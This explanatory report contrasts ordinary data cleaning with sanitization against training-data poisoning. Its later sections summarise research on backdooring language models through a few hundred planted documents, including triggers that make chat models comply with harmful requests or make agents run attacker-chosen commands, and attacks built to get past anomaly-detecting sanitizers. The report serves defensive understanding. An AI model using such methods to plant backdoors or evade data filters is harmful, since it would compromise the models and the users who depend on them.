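# Data sanitization against poisoning and ordinary data cleaning: how they differ and how to combine them

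## What data cleaning and data sanitization each remove

Data cleaning and data sanitization both deal with bad records in a dataset before it is used to train a machine-learning model. Data cleaning finds accidental faults, meaning wrong values, wrong labels, missing values and duplicates, and repairs or removes them. Data sanitization finds and removes planted records, which are training records that an adversary added or altered to harm the model. Adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves is called poisoning.

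Data cleaning and data sanitization both matter because a model learns its rules from examples. To predict incomes, for instance, a lender collects records of people, each labeled with the right answer, and a training algorithm fits a rule to them. An error in the records can become an error in the rule, whoever introduced it.

### Six records

*Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (Tae, Roh and colleagues, 2019) uses a training set small enough to check by eye. The task is to predict whether a person will have a high income, labeled 1 for yes and 0 for no.

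| Record | Name | Gender | Age | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | M | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | Joe | M | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | Joseph | M | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | Sally | F | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | Sally | F | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | Sally | F | 300 | 1 |

Tae and colleagues treat Joe and Joseph as one person because their ages match and Joe is short for Joseph. They treat the Sallys aged 30 and 40 as two people because their ages are so far apart. Both judgements could be wrong, since two men aged 20 called Joe and Joseph could easily live in the same town, and one mistyped digit could turn 30 into 40.

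Record 6 gives an age of 300, which is certainly wrong, but the table doesn't show how the error arose. Someone may have typed an extra zero. Without it, the record matches record 4 in every column, so it would be a duplicate as well as a typo. Or, as Tae and colleagues point out, it may be a real attack meant to confuse the training.

The right treatment depends on whether the age was a typo or an adversary planted the record. If it was a typo, correcting the age to 30 fixes it and leaves only the possible duplicate to deal with. If an adversary planted the record, the same correction removes the only visible sign of tampering and keeps a label that the adversary chose. Deleting the record would remove a planted label, but if the record was genuine, it would lose one of only three examples with a high income.

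### Honest faults and how cleaning treats them

Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, define a data error as a mismatch between what a database holds about a real thing and what it should hold. They list 35 types of error and warning sign for tables, and sort them into missing, incorrect and redundant data. Their running example, an invented staff database, contains many common errors. A salary of 65,000 is recorded as −65,000, and the surname Müller appears as "34ller". Phone numbers are missing, and employee 103 occurs twice, once as "Jessica, Jones" and once as "Jessica J.". Some gaps are harder to spot because someone filled them with "Unknown" or −99, and a program that averages the column will include the −99.

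The catalogue distinguishes errors from what it calls error indicators, which are patterns that may indicate an error but need someone's judgement. These include anomalies, or outliers, which are records that lie far from the others by some measure. An anomaly can be correct. In the same staff table, the head of security really does earn 205,000, although nobody else earns more than 68,600.

Wrong labels are also common. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites a range of 8 to 38 percent across several real-world datasets, where most of the errors come from people assigning labels by hand.

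Cleaning usually has two steps, detecting errors and repairing them. *Topology-Aware Subset Repair via Entropy-Guided Density and Graph Decomposition* (2026) sorts the methods into those based on rules, machine learning and statistical probability. The rules are constraints that correct data must satisfy. A domain constraint might require ages between 0 and 120. A key constraint forbids two rows with the same identifier. A functional dependency requires the value in one column to determine the value in another, as a department's number determines its name. Bhadauria and colleagues give an example that violates such a dependency, in which department 20 is listed as both "Human Resource" and "Human R.".

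When two rows break a rule of this sort, one of them contains an error, but it is often unclear which. Repair tools therefore use other evidence as well. HoloClean, which Whang and colleagues present as a leading example, combines constraints with statistics of the data and external dictionaries of valid values, and uses probabilistic inference to choose a repair.

One can drop rows with missing values or fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. Both carry risk, since a gap can itself be informative. In an intensive-care dataset that Whang and colleagues describe, how often a measurement is missing correlates with patients' mortality and diagnoses. To correct labels, one can have several people relabel the same record and take the majority vote. The TARS system instead uses each crowd worker's track record to find the labels most likely to be wrong and most worth checking.

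Removing duplicates requires entity resolution, which means deciding which records describe the same thing and merging them. Comparing every pair is impractical for large datasets because a million records make about 500 billion pairs. Practitioners therefore use blocking, where they compare records only within groups likely to contain duplicates, such as people with the same postcode.

Whang and colleagues report that data cleaning does not always improve model accuracy and sometimes reduces it, and that no single method is best in every case. These results come from CleanML, a framework for testing how cleaning methods affect model accuracy.

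### Kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning attacks by the adversary's goal for the trained model. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to raise the model's error across ordinary inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies it as an "availability" attack and gives an early example in which spam emails contain long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails associates ordinary words with spam and blocks mail that people want to read.

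Targeted poisoning is meant to change a model's output on a few chosen inputs while the rest stay correct. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, an attacker might want a street-sign classifier to label one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign without changing its output for any other sign.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST describes, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

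Someone judging a dataset by ordinary accuracy figures can detect only some kinds of poisoning. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave those metrics almost unchanged, because the model still gives the right answer on nearly everything in a normal test set.

Planted records can have correct labels, so checking labels won't catch them all. The spam emails above were in fact spam, and a filter's owner who checked their labels would have found nothing to correct. Often the adversary has no control over the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, for instance, but antivirus signatures or other outside tools then decide its label, and in other projects human experts assign or check the labels. An adversary in that position has to alter the rest of the record instead, typically with changes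 too slight for a person to notice, so that the label stays true. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more planted records to work.

NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice, but it lists documented cases. Attackers sent millions of emails trying to poison Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted many near-identical variants of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal service to make it misclassify the family. Data that developers collect from the web is more exposed. Large image datasets often consist of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls the content behind its links. In joint guidance, NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK (2025) put the cost of gaining enough control for effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some.

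### Words with more than one meaning

Papers on both subjects use "cluster" in two senses, so this report uses two terms. A cluster is a group of similar records, whether or not they describe the same thing. An entity group is a set of records judged to describe the same person, company, document or other thing. For example, the records for John, Joe and Joseph form a cluster because they all describe men aged 20. That cluster contains two entity groups, one with John's record and one with Joe's and Joseph's.

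Tae and colleagues use clusters as groups of candidate duplicates, which still need comparing. The agencies' guidance lists clustering as a technique for removing duplicates, and in NIST's account of backdoor defences, defenders hope the poisoned samples will form their own cluster. A reader who assumes that all the records in a cluster describe the same entity will merge too many of them. Merging all three men would be a false merge, which treats records of different things as one, and a majority vote on the label would then leave no man in the table with a high income.

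Outside this field, "data sanitization" has other meanings unrelated to poisoning. It can mean erasing a drive so that nobody can recover its contents, which the agencies' guidance covers as "media sanitization". It can also mean removing or masking personal details in a dataset. Usage is loose even within the field, since the same guidance recommends data sanitization against outliers, noise and "other potentially poisoned inputs".

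### Two traditions

Data cleaning developed around official statistics and databases. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) traces record linkage, the older name for entity resolution, to a 1946 paper by Dunn. Dunn described it as assembling the information that refers to one individual and saw it as a logistics problem. In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues used computation to link demographic records such as marriages and births, with blocking to keep the work manageable.

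Fellegi and Sunter gave the method its mathematical form in 1969. For each pair of records one notes the pattern of agreement, for example "same age, similar first name", and computes

R = P(pattern | same person) / P(pattern | different people).

The rule classifies pairs with a high ratio as links, pairs with a low ratio as non-links, and those in between as possible links. *A Primer on the Data Cleaning Pipeline* (2023) notes that this rule is optimal under statistical decision theory. The probabilities describe how records of real people tend to agree and differ, but they don't account for someone who writes a record to obtain a particular ratio.

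Security researchers came to the problem much later, starting from deliberate attacks. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Around that time, Gabriela Cretu, Angelos Stavrou and colleagues were working with anomaly sensors, programs that build a model of normal network traffic and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor will treat that attack as normal from then on. The group outlined a remedy in *Data Sanitization* (2007) and tested it more extensively in *Casting out Demons* (2008). NIST counts it as the first sanitization procedure for unlabeled data.

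The procedure rests on time. Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers, about four million packets, and cut the first 300 hours into slices of three hours. They trained a small model on each slice, 100 in all, and let every model vote on every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. A packet's score is the weighted share of models that find it abnormal:

score = (1/W) Σ wᵢLᵢ,

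where Lᵢ is 1 if model i finds the packet abnormal and 0 if not, wᵢ is the weight of model i, and W is the sum of the weights. Packets with a score above a threshold V go out, and the final sensor trains on what remains. A slice that contains the attack yields a model that votes "normal" on it. With equal weights, then, if a share N of the slices contains the attack, its score is at most 1 − N, and the vote can catch it only while 1 − N is greater than V.

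Anagram, one of the two sensors, detected none of the attack packets in the last 100 hours after training on the raw traffic and all of them after training on the sanitized traffic, with false alarms on at most 0.34 percent of packets. Payl, the other sensor, improved on every server but never detected more than 87 percent of the attack packets.

Those attacks, though, were exploits of web-forum software that happened to be in the recorded traffic, and nothing suggests that anyone had put them there to mislead the sensor. To imitate an adversary who does that, Cretu and colleagues inserted one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic that the models voted on. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent, depending on the server. When the attack is in every slice, N is 1 and no threshold helps. Exchanging models of abnormal traffic with other sites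 restored the rate to 100 percent, which works as long as the adversary has not poisoned those sites in the same way.

The vote also removes legitimate traffic that is unusual, such as the random part of a web cookie, so in practice sanitization did some data cleaning from the start. Cretu and colleagues intended this because they wanted training data that was "regular" as well as free of attacks, but they conceded in the 2007 paper that losing rare legitimate events might cause more false alarms.

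### "An extreme version of data cleaning"

Whang and colleagues write that data sanitization "can be viewed as an extreme version of data cleaning". The phrase first appeared in the 2019 paper with the six records, which Steven Whang co-wrote. That paper uses it to justify running cleaning and sanitization together in one component.

The view that sanitization is an extreme form of cleaning has much to support it. Both are applied to the same table before training, and both have to deal with the impossible age in record 6. They also share tools, including clustering, comparison with neighbours, and detectors that give each record an anomaly score and remove those above a threshold. An organisation that runs them as separate projects will do much of the work twice, and one project may undo what the other needs. The word "extreme" is also technically defensible if an adversary is treated as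 the worst case of noise, since robust statistics has studied worst-case corruption for decades.

The phrase is a misleading guide to practice because it suggests that planted records are the dirtiest data and so should be the easiest to find. They are often less conspicuous than honest typos, such as the one that makes Sally 300 years old. Whang and colleagues write in the same passage that adversaries design poison to be difficult to detect, and Tae and colleagues say that newer attacks generate records close to the normal distribution of the data.

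An attacker can change planted errors to get past a defence. If a data cleaner introduces a rule against ages over 120, typists go on making the same slips, and the rule catches next month's about as well as last month's. But an attacker who learns of the rule can plant a false age of 45. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built three attacks that get past a broad range of common anomaly detectors. Adding 3 percent of planted data raised the error of a spam filter from 3 to 24 percent, and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 percent. A detector's success against last year's poison is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and chooses planted records to pass it.

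The comparison below describes the typical case, but there are exceptions. Honest errors can share a cause, such as when someone adds amounts in different currencies without converting them, and a sanitizer may sometimes repair a record instead of removing it.

| | Data cleaning | Data sanitization |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Slips, faulty forms, careless labelling, badly merged databases | An adversary who adds or alters records |
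| Dependence between errors | Mostly separate accidents, sometimes with a common cause | Often chosen together for a joint effect |
| Response to the defence | None | An adaptive attacker picks records that pass it |
| Usual action | Correct the value, fill the gap or merge the duplicates | Remove the record |
| Test of success | Values match the real world, and the model does better on ordinary inputs | The model behaves correctly even when the attacker knows the defence |

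## Why planted errors do more damage than random ones

Random errors point in different directions, so in a large dataset they mostly cancel. An adversary can make planted errors all point the same way, so they add up and shift even a simple average.

### An average with thirty bad values

Suppose a courier company has recorded 1,000 delivery times with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. Its cleaning script removes any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, so anything below 20 or above 80 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, the script removes two or three genuine records.

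Now suppose accidents corrupt 30 of the 1,000 records, each adding an error to the true time. The errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about 30 × √30, or 164 minutes, which moves the mean by about 0.16 minutes. The script then removes about a third of the faulty values, which roughly halves the shift.

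An adversary who knows the limits can instead replace 30 records with the value 79, and all 30 will pass the script. Each is 29 above the mean, so together they raise the mean by 30 × 29 / 1,000, or 0.87.

The gap widens as the dataset grows, even if the share of bad values stays at 3 percent:

| Values | Bad values | Typical shift from random errors, before removal | Shift from values planted at 79 |
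|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.016 | 0.87 |

If a share p of n values is bad, random errors with standard deviation σ typically move the mean by σ√(p/n). Planted values can move it by up to p × D, where D is the distance from the mean to the cut-off (here, 0.03 × 30 = 0.9). Collecting more data shrinks the effect of random errors but not that of planted ones, because p × D does not depend on n.

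More data can even make matters worse by making the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. With 100,000 values, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would be about 50.87 ± 0.07, far from the true mean of 50.

Thirty copies of 79 would look odd in a histogram, because only about two genuine values in a thousand are that high. But the adversary could instead spread the planted values evenly between 70 and 80 and still move the mean by 0.75.

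### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians often describe bad data with a model named after Peter Huber, who published on the subject in 1964. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, use it for text that contains gibberish. In the notation used here, it is

P_mixed = (1 − p) P_clean + p P_bad.

Each record comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − p and from some other distribution with probability p. The model places no restriction on P_bad, so it covers accidents and attacks alike. The mean of the mixture differs from the clean mean by

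p × (mean of P_bad − mean of P_clean).

For the courier's random errors, the two means are equal, so any shift in a real sample is due to chance. For the planted values, P_bad puts all its probability at 79, so the means differ by 0.03 × 29 = 0.87.

A tighter cut-off would leave the adversary less room, but it would also discard more genuine extremes. That hardly matters for delivery times, but it matters a great deal for incomes or insurance claims, where a few very large genuine values make up much of the mean. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analyse this trade-off in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. Suppose the chance that a genuine value exceeds u falls off as u^(−q), with q above 1, and the analyst lowers every value above a limit τ to τ. This distorts the mean by roughly τ^(−(q−1)), while planted values at the limit distort it by roughly p × τ. Raising τ reduces the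 first error but increases the second, and the best compromise leaves an error proportional to p^((q−1)/q).

With q = 2, the error scales with the square root of p, the planted share. Cutting that share a hundredfold, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, would therefore reduce the error only tenfold.

### Two theorems about wrong labels

Similar results hold for models that learn to classify. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for such learning, now called "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner sees examples labeled by an unknown rule and must, with high probability, return a rule whose error is below a chosen level e.

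Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, asked what happens when some labels are wrong at random. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. The search sometimes misses a stash, or finds contraband that someone else slipped into an innocent traveller's bag. In their model, each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others.

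Consider a candidate rule that misjudges a share d of travellers. It conflicts with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The probability of a conflict is therefore

d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p).

The true rule misjudges no one (d = 0), so it conflicts only with the wrong labels, which are a share p of the total. As long as p is below one half, every other rule conflicts with more labels. If 40 percent of labels are wrong, the true rule conflicts with 40 percent of all labels, and a rule that misjudges 5 percent of travellers conflicts with 41 percent. With a large enough sample, the official can detect even that small difference and choose the rule with the fewest conflicts.

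Angluin and Laird proved that this works for any finite set of candidate rules and any p below one half. The official doesn't need to know p, only that it is below one half. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2p)², so going from 10 percent wrong labels to 40 percent takes 16 times as many. Finding the best rule can also take an impractical amount of computation, although Angluin and Laird give an efficient algorithm for one important class of logical formulas.

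In 1985 Valiant considered a much harsher kind of error. With probability p, an adversary who knows the true rule chooses the whole record, meaning both the traveller and the label. Valiant found an algorithm that tolerates a low rate of such errors and suspected that learning might be "only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, confirmed the suspicion. They proved that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if

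p < e / (1 + e).

To keep its error to 5 percent, a learner needs the corrupted share of its training data to stay below 4.76 percent. This limit holds for almost any class of rules, however much data and computing power the learner has.

The proof works because the adversary can make two different truths produce identical data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short version of the proof in which the two truths differ on a single kind of case. For example, suppose a lender has 2,100 loan records and an adversary planted 100 of them (4.76 percent). Self-employed people make up 5 percent of applicants, so 100 of the 2,000 genuine records describe them. Suppose also that either all self-employed applicants repay or none do, and the lender already knows whether each of the other applicants will repay.

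If self-employed applicants repay, the 100 genuine records show repayment, and the adversary plants 100 records of self-employed people who defaulted. If they default, the adversary plants 100 records of self-employed people who repaid. Either way, the lender sees 100 self-employed applicants who repaid and 100 who defaulted, so no algorithm can tell from the data which case is true. Any fixed answer the lender chooses for this group will be wrong for 5 percent of all applicants in one of the two cases. Ten times as much data, with the same share planted, would only produce 1,000 records of each kind.

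A learner can come close to this limit. The true rule conflicts only with planted records, so it conflicts with at most a share p of the data. A rule with error e conflicts with at least (1 − p)e of the data. The rule with the fewest conflicts therefore has an error of at most p/(1 − p), apart from sampling error, or about 3.1 percent when p is 3 percent.

According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), no fixed rule can guarantee a lower error rate, but a learner allowed to answer at random can halve it. For example, the lender could toss a coin for each self-employed applicant and would be wrong about 2.5 percent of applicants on average, whichever possibility is true.

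Practical training methods can do much worse than the best possible learner, and the spam filter that Koh and colleagues attacked did. One reason is that most methods minimise a smoother penalty than a count of conflicts, and under that penalty one extreme record can outweigh many ordinary ones.

### Random errors in trained models

Experiments with neural networks mostly support the idea that random label errors cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added wrongly labeled images to standard datasets while keeping the number of correctly labeled ones fixed. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, they added 100 randomly labeled images for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 expected from pure guessing. A small network still classified 91 percent of the test digits correctly.

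Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes. Accuracy held up well until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one, the same kind of tie the adversary creates for the lender. As in the theory, the network needed more data when there was more noise. To reach 90 percent accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean examples with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. They state that they assume the errors come from a random process and not an adversary.

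More recent work finds the same pattern in large datasets but not everywhere. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained an image classifier on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. When half the labels were wrong, its accuracy fell only from 73.8 to 71.1 percent with the same total amount of training. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, even though Peng and Jin trained the classifier for longer to make up for the wrong labels. The drop was largest for image generators. When asked for a particular class, a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels produced pictures that a separate classifier recognised as that class 94 percent of the time. With half the labels wrong, the figure was 41 percent.

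For language models, the effect depends on where the random text appears. Ru and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text mixed with random tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. With 20 percent random tokens, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only about 1 percent, and average accuracy on four text classification tasks did not fall. They argue that real text never contains such gibberish, so what the model learns from it hardly affects its predictions on real text.

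Peng and Jin corrupted some of the tokens that GPT-2 had to predict within real text. When they corrupted about 23 percent of these tokens, the loss rose by 10 percent.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, dispute the idea that random noise is nearly harmless. They argue that Ru and colleagues tested too narrow a kind of noise, drawn from the whole vocabulary. Real junk such as hash codes repeats a few characters. When Zhang and colleagues inserted random tokens from a set of five, some training runs diverged, meaning that the loss shot up and stayed up. Larger models diverged more often, and depth mattered more than width. With 5 percent noise, a 35-layer model diverged in 15 percent of runs, while no model diverged on clean data. Training runs are expensive, so divergence is a real loss, but engineers can see it on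 the loss curve, where a backdoor would not show up.

### 250 documents

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning by the share of the training data that the adversary controls. By that measure, large language models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1 percent of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

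Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times. Each planted document contained a stretch of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The intended backdoor would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

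The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

The planted gibberish resembled the random tokens that Ru and colleagues mixed in at 20 percent with little effect, but it became a backdoor because it always followed the same phrase. Extra clean text may also have failed to help for this reason, because if it never contains the trigger, it doesn't contradict the planted documents.

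Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing model and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned chat models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed.

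Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the first stage of training, survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training and made the agents run a command of the attacker's choice. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command on 93 percent of prompts with one kind of trigger. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

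The attack was much weaker with less poison. With another kind of trigger, a single training run gave 20 percent when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training set. When Hu and colleagues cut the planted text to a two-hundredth of that, or 2,500 documents, the figure fell to 1.4 percent. They kept the training set the same size, so the number and the share of planted documents fell together, and the experiment can't show which mattered. But 250 documents are not always enough, since 2,500 had only a slight effect here.

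Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a set of digits that included 500 images with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The set also included correctly labeled images of other digits, and the classifier labeled those digits 7 only 9.8 percent of the time when they had the patch. Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 correctly labeled images, without the patch, of the digits they had mislabeled, and the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

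The suggested explanation is that the poisoned images alone did not show whether the label 7 went with the patch or with those particular digits, and the clean images ruled out the digits. The effect is strongest when the clean data closely resembles the poison, and it still requires a minimum number of planted examples. Because of this effect, someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

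The corrupted share of the training data does seem to matter for overall quality, as opposed to backdoors. Halder and colleagues corrupted various fractions of language models' training text and measured the models' predictions on clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. Indiscriminate poisoning of a very large training set should therefore require a lot of corrupted text. One percent of 260 billion tokens is 2.6 billion, about 6,000 times as much text as the 250 documents contain.

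### Honest errors that don't cancel

Errors cancel only if they are largely independent and centred on the truth, and accidental errors often are not. If 3 percent of the courier's readings come from handsets whose clocks add 29 minutes, the mean rises by 0.87 minutes, just as it does under attack, and collecting more data won't remove the bias. Huber's formula gives the same result in both cases because it depends on where the bad values lie, not who produced them.

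Labels have the same problem. Suppose that self-employed applicants do repay, but one annotator handles half of their files and marks all of those applicants as defaulters. The lender then faces the same tie as before, without any adversary. Kearns and Li also had unintentional faults in mind, such as unreliable hardware and transmission equipment that fails repeatedly for a short time. They chose a worst-case model partly because such faults rarely follow a convenient distribution.

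Cleaning can turn random errors into systematic ones. If the courier's script had only the upper limit of 80, it would remove large positive errors and keep large negative ones. The random errors would then lower the mean by about 0.2, no matter how many records the company collected.

A clumsy adversary might plant delivery times of 500 minutes, and the script would remove all of them. But a faulty data feed that adds five minutes to a fifth of the records raises the mean by one minute, more than the 30 well-chosen values do, and nearly all of its errors pass the limits.

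The claim that planted errors do more damage is therefore about the worst case. For a given number of bad records and set of checks, an adversary can choose the most harmful values that will pass, whereas an accidental fault would produce them only by chance. The courier company should probably check its clocks and data feeds before it worries about poisoning if nobody outside the company can add records.

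## Telling an honest error from a planted one

Before correcting or deleting a suspicious record, an analyst has to judge whether it is more likely to be an accident or an attack. The record alone is seldom enough to tell. An age of 300 or a delivery time of 79 minutes could be either. Similarly, NIST cites a result showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without making further assumptions about the attack. The analyst therefore starts by writing those assumptions down.

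### The threat statement

A threat statement specifies who can write into the data, how much of it they can write, what they know, and what they would gain.

The courier company might write: "Northside, a subcontractor, makes 3 percent of deliveries and enters its own times. It knows the limits of 20 and 80 minutes because we return rejected records for correction. We set next year's targets from the mean, so Northside would get easier targets if it recorded longer times."

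This narrows the search to long times from Northside that fall just below 80 minutes. A time of 500 minutes from another contractor is probably an honest error, and so is a time of 22 minutes from Northside, because Northside has no reason to look fast.

It also helps to ask which parts of a record an outsider controls. Someone who can submit files but not label them can only mount clean-label attacks. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control of the finished model's inputs as well as the training data, because somebody has to supply the trigger. But sometimes the trigger could appear without the attacker's help. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with agents that run commands, one trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026).

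NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, and gray-box attackers, who fall in between. It calls full knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing defences against the worst case. Full knowledge of the cleaning rules is often a realistic assumption, though, because contributors can work out a range check from their rejected submissions.

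The statement needs updating if new data keeps arriving. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down within 24 hours because users had poisoned it. NIST observes that the attackers of Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal all created their records after the model's release and counted on later updates to include them.

Some attackers have no financial motive. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They give website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers collecting training data follow the links to what the organisers describe as a practically endless supply of poisoned data. A member told The Register that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs, and that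 the project's members work for major US AI companies. When the project started, it was unclear how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter the code out.

A company that collects code from the web would then write that anyone with a website can contribute, in any amount, and that some contributors may know how AI companies filter their data. The attackers want models to get worse in general, so this is indiscriminate poisoning, and ordinary coding tests of the model should reveal it if there is enough to matter. Individual files are harder to judge, because programmers publish buggy code by accident every day and a faulty file from Poison Fountain may look just like theirs.

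AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a later campaign by a Reddit group that was created in January and had 46,000 followers by August. For a while, false posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a web page without any training, so the incident doesn't show that the posts changed a trained model. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts clearly satirical. Readers may recognise the satire, but the posts could still do harm as training data, so a dataset's owner can't rely on the platform's judgement.

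### The size of the anomaly

A very large error is, if anything, a weak sign of an honest mistake. Many such errors have an obvious mechanical explanation, such as an extra zero, two swapped digits or the wrong unit. A delivery time of 500 may be 50 with an extra zero. An attacker who knows about a range check also has little reason to plant a value that fails it.

This is weak evidence, though. Some attackers are careless or don't know the checks, and others may imitate a typo, hoping that someone will repair the record and keep its label. A small anomaly is even weaker evidence, because genuine extremes and well-chosen planted values both fall just inside the limits.

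### The change in accuracy

Tae and colleagues propose a more direct test: remove a suspicious record and see how drastically the model's accuracy changes. They reason that attackers design poisoning to reduce accuracy, while dirty data "may have mixed results". They did not try this test in their experiments, which used clustering to find the planted records.

Done literally, the test requires a new training run for every record. Tae and colleagues suggest influence functions as a substitute. With these, the analyst trains the model once and estimates the effect of removing each record from the formula

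change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is the training record to remove, t is a test record, n is the number of training records, and L measures the model's error on a record. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes as each model parameter changes slightly. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the fitted parameters. (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z) estimates how much the parameters would change without z. Multiplying it by ∇L(t) estimates the resulting change in the error on t. A negative result means the model would do better on t without z.

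The estimate of how far the parameters move is easy to check for a mean. If the error on a value is half its squared distance from the mean, the gradient is the mean minus the value, and H is 1. Removing z therefore moves the mean by about (mean − z)/n. In the courier's 1,000 records, with a true mean of 50, an honest typo of 500 raises the mean by 0.45, and removing it lowers the mean by the same amount, which matches the formula. A single planted 79 raises the mean by only 0.029. The typo therefore looks about 15 times as suspicious as the planted value, although 30 planted 79s together raise the mean by 0.87, almost twice as much as the typo.

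An older method, "reject on negative impact" (RONI), adds records instead. Blaine Nelson and colleagues proposed it for spam filters in 2008. (NIST expands RONI as "Region of Non-Interest" but describes the same method.) The analyst trains a model with and without a candidate record and rejects the record if including it lowers accuracy. This suits poisoned spam that is full of words from legitimate mail, because one such email can noticeably damage a filter trained on a small sample. But every candidate needs its own training run. NIST notes that later methods reduced the computation.

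Neither removing nor adding single records exposes targeted attacks and backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. If a classifier misclassifies one particular stop sign in a test set of 10,000 signs, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. 凤凰网 reports that in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor activated on 0.0 percent of ordinary requests.

Single-record tests also miss coordinated groups, sometimes completely. Suppose an adversary adds 120 records of self-employed people who defaulted to the lender's 100 genuine records of self-employed people who repaid. A model that follows the majority will then predict default. Removing any one planted record still leaves a majority of 119 to 100, so the prediction stays the same and the change in accuracy is zero for each of the 120. Removing all of them at once would correct the prediction for 5 percent of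 applicants.

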